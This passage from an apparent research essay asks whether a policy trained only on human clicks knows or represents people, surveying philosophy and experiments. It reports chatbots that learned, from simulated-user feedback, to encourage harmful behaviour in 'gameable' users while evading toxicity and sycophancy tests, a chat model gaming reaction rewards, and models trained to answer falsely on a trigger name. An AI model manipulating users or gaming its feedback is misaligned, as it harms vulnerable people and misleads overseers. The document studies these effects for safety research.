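To show how the definitions differ, Fierro and colleagues questioned the language model Llama-3. It answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Because these answers contradict one another, it fails the true-belief definition for "platypuses are mammals". It passes the predictive definition because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always true.

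The predictive definition suits A best. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the task could determine which further propositions are relevant, and the only question in A's task is which wording to send. A may also have an excellent justification for something it doesn't believe, because Fierro and colleagues accept tracing a belief to training data as one possible rationale, and anyone with the trial log can see that W won because it got more clicks.

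The virtue definition could separate A from the forecaster, even though they hold the same bit from the same trials, because A's search served to get clicks and the forecaster's served to give correct answers. Philosophers liked this definition best in a survey of 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. It had the agreement of 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. Under a safety rule based on it, the forecaster could count as having knowledge about people while A, the policy that exploits them, passes.

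Some philosophers think that one can know a fact without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Colin Radford's example of Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and gets most of the other questions right. Radford says that Albert knows the date because he learned it and never forgot it, though he doesn't believe his own answer. One could say something similar about A, since the search found which wording works and W preserves the result. Radford's critics reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he doesn't know the date after all. Either way, A differs from Albert in that it has never answered a question about a person.

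Experts seem unlikely to agree about A when they disagree about systems that do answer questions. In the same survey, 54% of philosophers said the language models of the time didn't know anything, and 11% said they did. Computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31% saying they didn't and 34% saying they did.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues ask what makes an internal state a representation, which is a less demanding question than what makes it knowledge. They group their four conditions into three levels. Level 1 requires only that a state carry information. Level 2 adds relevance to the system's goals or a usable format, usually both. Level 3 requires that the state affect what the system does. They don't consider the higher levels more correct, since each level suits different research. In the table, the levels apply to information about T, Level 2 requires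 both conditions, and the goal is either getting clicks or correctly stating which wording works.

| System | Level 1: carries information | Level 2: useful and usable | Level 3: used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained exploiter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, reactive exploiter | Yes, a little | Yes, after a click | Yes |
| C, recorder | Yes | Yes, for a reader that can count | No |
| D, locked log | Yes | Only for a reader with the private key | No |
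| E, forecaster | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its announcements |

A qualifies at every level, but Level 3 shows only that W affects what A does, not what W represents. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain controls its strike at prey, but they still debate whether the activity there represents food or small moving objects. Baker and colleagues also think a system could plausibly have representations at all three levels without beliefs or genuine understanding.

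Level 3 excludes information the system can't use yet, which is a particular problem for inspectors. Someone might memorise a foreign phrase by its sound, without knowing what it means. The phrase hardly affects their behaviour until they learn the language. The robot vacuum's unused model of psychology could be like this, so an inspector looking for it would have to work at Level 2 and guess what the vacuum might later be able to do.

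Levels 2 and 3 also require a user, which need not be the system that contains the representation. Some birds pretend to be injured to lure a predator away from their young. The trick works because the predator represents the bird as injured prey, so Baker and colleagues say we can consider the bird a user of the predator's representation. An exploitative policy may work the same way. "Reply today or lose your place" gets clicks if readers believe they have a place to lose. The model that makes the message effective is in the readers' heads, and A needs to store only which words activate it. This is perhaps the best reason to deny that A models people, although readers are no safer if it doesn't.

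### Whether knowledge depends on the observer

Commenters on Flint's opening post suggested that there may be no fact about what A knows apart from somebody's way of describing it. Chris_Leong thought that particles represent something only within an interpretative framework, and that whether a piece of storage contains knowledge depends in practice on which frameworks exist around it. Leong also doubted that knowledge independent of any goal would have a neat definition. Charlie Steiner went further, saying that knowledge is part of the agent-like model we use to describe a system, and that how we should apply the model depends on context and our perspective.

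Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this view. Taking what he called the intentional stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this method predicts its behaviour reliably across many situations. He didn't think this made belief arbitrary, because the method works on some systems and not others, and anyone who refused to use it would miss real patterns.

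The method adds very little in A's case. If we suppose that A wants clicks and believes people prefer urgency, we can predict that it will send urgent messages, but we can predict the same thing more simply by saying that it sends whatever wording is in its memory. The two descriptions give different predictions only if people's preference changes and the change is widely reported. We would then expect an agent that wanted clicks to switch, but A carries on as before. We could explain this by saying that A never received the news, but attributing beliefs to a system that can't receive any news rarely helps us predict it. A sender that reacted sensibly to many kinds of news would be much harder to predict without mentioning what it believed about people.

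Flint accepted that knowledge is relative to a goal, but didn't think this made it merely a matter of perspective. He asked Leong to imagine an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe and designed so that any intelligent species could decode it. Is there really no objective difference, he asked, between this artifact and an ordinary rock from space? The artifact would help almost any finder with almost any goal, so the difference hardly depends on who finds it. Even when the reader does matter, what that reader can learn needn't be a matter of opinion. Everybody can agree that the locked log (D) is readable only with the private key.

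Unlike the artifact, W isn't independent of its readers. If aliens found A's file after humans had died out, they could work out that it produced one of two strings of symbols, but they couldn't tell from the file that the string had ever influenced anyone. They might reconstruct more from a large policy with thousands of settings for people's ages, habits and past behaviour. W is useful only to somebody who has people to send messages to, but that includes A's owner.

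### A rule against modelling people

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for building AI without human models could lead to a rule that a system must not model people, and what the rule prohibited would depend on which of these views it adopted. If carrying information about people counted as modeling them, the rule would prohibit all five systems, including the locked log nobody can read. If modeling required beliefs or assertions, the rule would prohibit the forecaster, which sends people nothing, and permit A. Developers would then have a reason to train exploitative policies directly and avoid building systems that make predictions about people, even though explicit predictions are easier to inspect.

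If the rule covered only information that a system uses, it would apply to both exploiters but would permit the vacuum's model of psychology until the vacuum acted on it. A rule that covered only representations of people would lead to disputes over what a file represents. A company could say that its file represents message wordings and click totals rather than people, and cite Dretske's definition of information in support.

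Regulators could instead prohibit developers from keeping a policy because of how people responded to it. This rule would cover A and the policy that checks the clock, without anyone having to decide what either of them knows. It would not cover a system that learned psychology from video and never gained reward by using it, so regulators would still need a separate rule about usable information. It would also prohibit much that seems harmless, such as an online shop testing which of two button colours gets more orders, unless regulators specified which responses developers may not optimise for.

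## What experiments on trained policies show

Researchers have trained several systems that resemble the trained exploiter (A), and some of them have influenced real people. Most of these systems had a source of knowledge that A lacks. Some practised on a separate model that predicts people, and others started as language models already trained on a great deal of human writing. To use these experiments as evidence about A, we have to distinguish between what the policy learned from people's responses and what it got elsewhere.

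### Steering people with rewards and stimuli

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained networks to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. They collected records of people doing each task under ordinary conditions and trained a "learner model" to predict each person's next action. They then froze the learner model and trained another network, the adversary, to control it. The adversary outputs rewards or stimuli, not predictions. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward, and then tested it on new people.

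In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley or sad face showed whether the choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to make people favour a target square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 people in the test chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The adversary tended to put rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square.

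The learner model kept running during these tests, tracking each person's choices and passing its internal state to the adversary. Anyone inspecting the whole system would therefore find an explicit predictor of people, so the system is a poor stand-in for A. The same is true of the system used in a trust game, where the adversary decided how much of people's investments to repay. When rewarded for its own earnings, the adversary repaid generously at first and nothing in the last round.

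The remaining task is closer to A. People had to press a key for a common stimulus and not press it for a rare one, which made up 10% of 350 trials. The adversary chose the order of the stimuli using only the trial number and a count of the stimuli so far. It received no information about the participant and no longer needed the learner model. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare stimuli late in the task, when people were more likely to get them wrong.

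Like W, this ordering works because of a fact about people that isn't stated in the policy. By the data-processing inequality, the adversary can't contain more information about people than the learner model it was trained against. The experiment doesn't show whether a search that used only people's responses, without a predictor, would have found the same ordering.

Dezfouli and colleagues also ran something close to a transplant test. They trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from rewards, and then swapped the opponents. The table shows how often each opponent chose the target square.

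| Adversary trained on | Opponent: model of people | Opponent: model of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Flint's procedure compares each adversary moved to a new opponent with the adversary trained against that opponent. The gap is 18.3 points against the model of people and 18.6 against the model of Q-learning, so both adversaries were acting on information specific to their original opponents. But the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues shows that both opponents in the swap were simulations, and nobody moved an adversary from one human population to another.

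The gap may also measure more than the adversary's own knowledge. The network that modelled people had ten memory cells and the one that modelled Q-learning had five, so an adversary trained to take input from one could not take input from the other without modification. The adversary presumably kept using its original learner model to track the new opponent, as it did with real people. If so, the experiment transferred both the adversary and its learner model, and the lost performance reflects their combined knowledge.

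### What feedback taught a chatbot

Language models are first pretrained to predict large amounts of text, so a chatbot that exploits people may be using knowledge it had before it was rewarded for how they respond. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on ratings from simulated users, played by language models. Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, and the same model usually supplied the ratings. Training reinforced the conversations with the highest ratings and discouraged those with the lowest.

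In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or smoking. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Mutual information is oddly low for this result. When 2% of users are gameable, the entropy of whether a user is gameable is only 0.14 bits, so a policy that identified these users perfectly would have only that much mutual information with each user's type. This is a fifth of A's mutual information with people's preference, although the harm to the gameable users could be severe.

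The gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model had presumably already learned in pretraining what gullible people are like and how to encourage someone. Feedback may have taught it little more than when to use that knowledge.

In a variant of the experiment that separates the two sources better, gameable users differed from other users only in their favourite colour. A gameable user's profile might mention a lucky red armband, while another user's might mention a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red. Pretraining could help it recognise a liking for red, but ordinary text doesn't suggest that such people reward bad advice, so the chatbot must have learned that link from feedback. The link amounts to about one bit, red rather than blue, and the chatbot acquired it the same way A acquired W.

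The chatbot learned harmful behaviour faster in the colour variant than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful. If so, knowing more about people could slow exploitation, at least at first.

In another variant, gameable and other users began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. With equal numbers of both, this behaviour carries 0.23 bits about the user's type. By the data-processing inequality, the chatbot's state, including the conversation so far, must hold at least as much. The trained weights can't hold this information, because every user is new. They encode how to use people's replies, and the chatbot gets information about each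 user during the conversation, much as the reactive exploiter (B) gets its information from each click.

The people in these experiments were simulated, and the chatbot usually shared its pretraining with the model that rated it, which gave it an unusual advantage. This advantage wasn't necessary for learning harmful behaviour, since models from the separate Gemma-2 family also learned it.

Standard tests detected little of what the chatbots had learned. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often didn't change, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. When Williams and colleagues had a chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of what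 the chatbot knew.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes cruder behaviour in a chat model optimised to attract "love" reactions from real users. Users tend to give these reactions at the end of a conversation. The share of the model's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly optimised version, which sometimes said goodbye at every turn. The model had learned that goodbyes attract reactions, but it didn't limit them to the situations in which users liked them. However, training used a separate reward model to predict the reactions, so the mistake may have come from that predictor and not from the chat model.

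### Plans inside an agent that outputs only moves

A policy that outputs no predictions may still contain them. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent trained for 250 million steps of play. The agent chooses one move at a time and is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model for working out the consequences of its moves.

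Linear probes were trained to predict, from the agent's internal state, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the board and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either answer could also be "never". These probes did far better than probes that read the raw board, so the agent's processing had added usable information, though not mutual information.

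Part of the advantage may simply come from differences in the information available to the probes. The baseline probes in the main comparison received only one square or a three-by-three patch, whereas the agent's state at that square could include information from all over the board. The probes on the agent's state might therefore have benefited from information that the agent had merely moved closer together.

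The interventions give stronger evidence. In 200 specially designed levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. Bush and colleagues used the probes to alter its internal state so that it represented never stepping on the short route and starting along the long one. It then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Similar changes in random directions succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases. In levels where they tried to make it push a box by a longer route, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

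This meets the requirement in Baker and colleagues' Level 3 that a representation affect what the system does. The decoded plans also improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as expected if it was using the time to search for a solution. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network and found connections that encode how each move changes a position. They describe these connections as part of a learned transition model, which would make them part of a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense.

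So the lack of predictions in a policy's output is no evidence about whether the policy represents the future. Sokoban players do badly if they don't look ahead, while A only needs to get the next click.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studies a similar question in agents that work with partners. The agents learn only from the task and must infer hidden traits, such as how quickly a partner performs each job. As the title indicates, they developed internal models of their partners only when those models mattered. This suggests that the training task deserves as much of an inspector's attention as the output. A policy that does better by distinguishing many kinds of people seems more likely to represent them than one that sends everyone the same message.

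### Representations of users in chatbots

Several studies have looked for representations of people in ordinary chatbots. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained linear probes on thousands of synthetic conversations to find a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the internal state of LLaMa2Chat-13B. Its dashboard shows users these attributes and lets them change the internal representation, which changes the chatbot's answers.

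*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses this information into a separate "user vector" for each of three newer models. Probes could read user attributes from the compressed vector almost as well as from the full internal state. To steer a model, the method adds the difference between the average vectors for two groups, such as two age groups. The paper also tests random vectors over the same range of strengths. This control matters because the added vectors can be up to twice the usual size of the internal state, and a vector that large might change a model's answers whatever its direction.

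A probe might succeed only because people of different ages write differently. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well one can predict the attribute from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is how well one can predict it from everything the model received. The useful figure is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

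the share of the available improvement that the probe recovers. Garg re-examined four well-known claims about language models, including the claim that they represent their users' demographics. Some of the four claims held up against a floor computed from the input text alone, while the text itself largely explained the others. A high probe score therefore isn't enough to establish that a model represents its users.

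If changing the internal state changes the answers, that is better evidence that the model uses the information. But it doesn't show what the information is about, as with the visual cells that respond to an edge. A direction labelled "older adult" might represent the user's age or just a writing style common among older people, and changing either could make the answers more formal.

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found this kind of mismatch in a language model that was given written profiles of users. Editing a profile smoothly moved the user's position in the model's internal representation. The researchers also compared how the model grouped 1,500 users internally with the genre each person had mostly reviewed (romance, crime or action). Agreement was no better than chance, with a normalised mutual information of 0.0038 on a scale from zero to one. The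 groups reflected the profiles' wording. The model may still have had information about people's tastes, because a probe trained to predict the genre might find information that grouping by overall similarity misses.

Probes can also find information that would be useful for influencing people. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used them to track persuasion and personality traits through conversations, and found that people with higher neuroticism scores tended to remain unpersuaded. This shows that a linear predictor can extract such information from a model reading a conversation, but not that a policy trained to persuade people would learn or use it.

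### Internal answers that contradict the output

Experiments on eliciting latent knowledge address a different case, in which a system does make statements, but false ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob's answer was the true sum with its first digit increased by one.

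Linear probes trained on Alice's examples usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When trained only on easy questions, the best method recovered 75% of the gap on hard questions. Another method learned what the internal states looked like on Alice's easy questions and flagged states that looked different. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

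This is good evidence that a model's output can contradict information that is easy to read from its internal state. It supports Flint's aim of looking for knowledge without trusting answers. But the result depends on help that an inspector of A wouldn't have. Mallen and colleagues trained all the models to give correct answers in Alice's contexts, which would encourage them to keep those answers available internally. Nothing trains A to state a fact about people in any context. Methods that looked for the truth without labelled answers also did much worse on hard questions when they used all the examples, recovering 15% and 36% of the gap.

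Later work has extended the methods to other kinds of hidden knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. Both questioning the model and examining its internals could reveal the word. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an additional persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of attaching an external probe. Researchers use these methods on systems that already use language, and would have much less to examine in a finished exploiter that only chooses between two messages.

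### The missing experiment

None of these studies ran the transplant or scrambling test, or measured usable information, on a policy trained purely on human responses. Dezfouli and colleagues came closest to a transplant, but their opponents were simulated and their adversaries had trained on a predictor. No published study seems to have done any of these on such a policy, although the relevant work is spread across several fields and one could easily have escaped notice.

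The experiment would require fairly few resources with simulated people. Researchers could create 200 populations, half of which respond better to urgent messages and half to flattering ones, as in the wording example. In half of the populations that respond better to urgency, people would fear losing their place, and in the other half they would obey any deadline. Researchers would then use a search to train a new policy in each population, using clicks alone.

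All the policies should start as the same small random network, so that none has any pretraining and their internal states are easier to compare. Training shouldn't involve learning to predict clicks, as many forms of reinforcement learning do, so a simple black-box search would be best. The researchers would also train control policies on shuffled click reports. Any knowledge a test detected in these controls would be a false positive.

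Once training was complete, the researchers would freeze the policies and take five measurements:

1. To estimate mutual information, they would compare each policy's preferred wording with its population's preference. If the policies resembled A, about 190 of the 200 would match. That gives 0.71 bits, with a range of roughly 0.60 to 0.86 to allow for sampling error.
2. For the transplant test, they would move each policy to a population with the opposite preference and compare it with the policies trained there.
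3. For the scrambling test, they would reassign the policies to populations at random.
4. To measure usable information, they would give every policy the same recipients' profiles and record its internal states. A simple probe would learn from some of the populations to predict the preferences of the others.
5. To test for a model of people's motives, they would signal to the policy that its recipients had learned the deadline was false, and record only the next message.

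Garg's floor and ceiling would help interpret the probe. The floor is zero because the profiles are the same for every policy and so provide no information about which population trained it. The ceiling is the information about the population that the training log contains, which is 0.81 bits in the wording example. A probe that found 0.71 bits would recover 88% of that. The comparison would be especially useful if some populations were harder to learn about than others. In one of Garg's tests, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered about the same share as before.

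The motive test is the hardest to design, because a network trained from scratch can't respond sensibly to a signal it has never received. Its training would have to include the signal with some messages but never with the urgent one. It would also need messages that give a date without threatening a loss, since clicks on the original two wordings contain no information about motives. With the click rates from the wording example, the researchers could expect roughly these results:

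| Measurement | Policy that stores only which wording works | Policy that also tracks why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the preferred wording | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Loss after a transplant | 18 points | 18 points |
| Loss after scrambling | 9 points | 9 points |
| Information about people's motives | None | Some |
| Clicks after the news, where people had preferred urgency | About 17% | Up to 20% |

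The favourite-colour experiment could provide a version of this test for pretrained models. People who liked red would be gameable in half of the training runs, and people who liked blue in the other half. All the chatbots would share the same pretraining, so a consistent difference between chatbots from the red and blue runs would have to come from feedback. Moving a chatbot from a red run to a blue one would test whether it still gave harmful advice to people who liked red, although they were no longer gameable.

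Simulated people can respond only in ways that their designers or the language model playing them allows. There is some evidence that what a policy learns from them can still apply to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models trained to sell products to simulated customers also became better at writing descriptions that made real people more likely to buy. But the policies in the missing experiment could succeed by exploiting quirks of the simulation, so researchers would eventually have to repeat it with real people.

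Dezfouli and colleagues considered it impractical to train their adversaries directly on people, because people respond slowly and training needs a very large number of samples. Companies that already optimise messages for clicks don't have that problem. A company that trains separate policies for several regions with a common language could swap the policies between regions for a day and measure the change in clicks. The policies could choose something as harmless as the colour of a button, provided that people in different regions preferred different colours.
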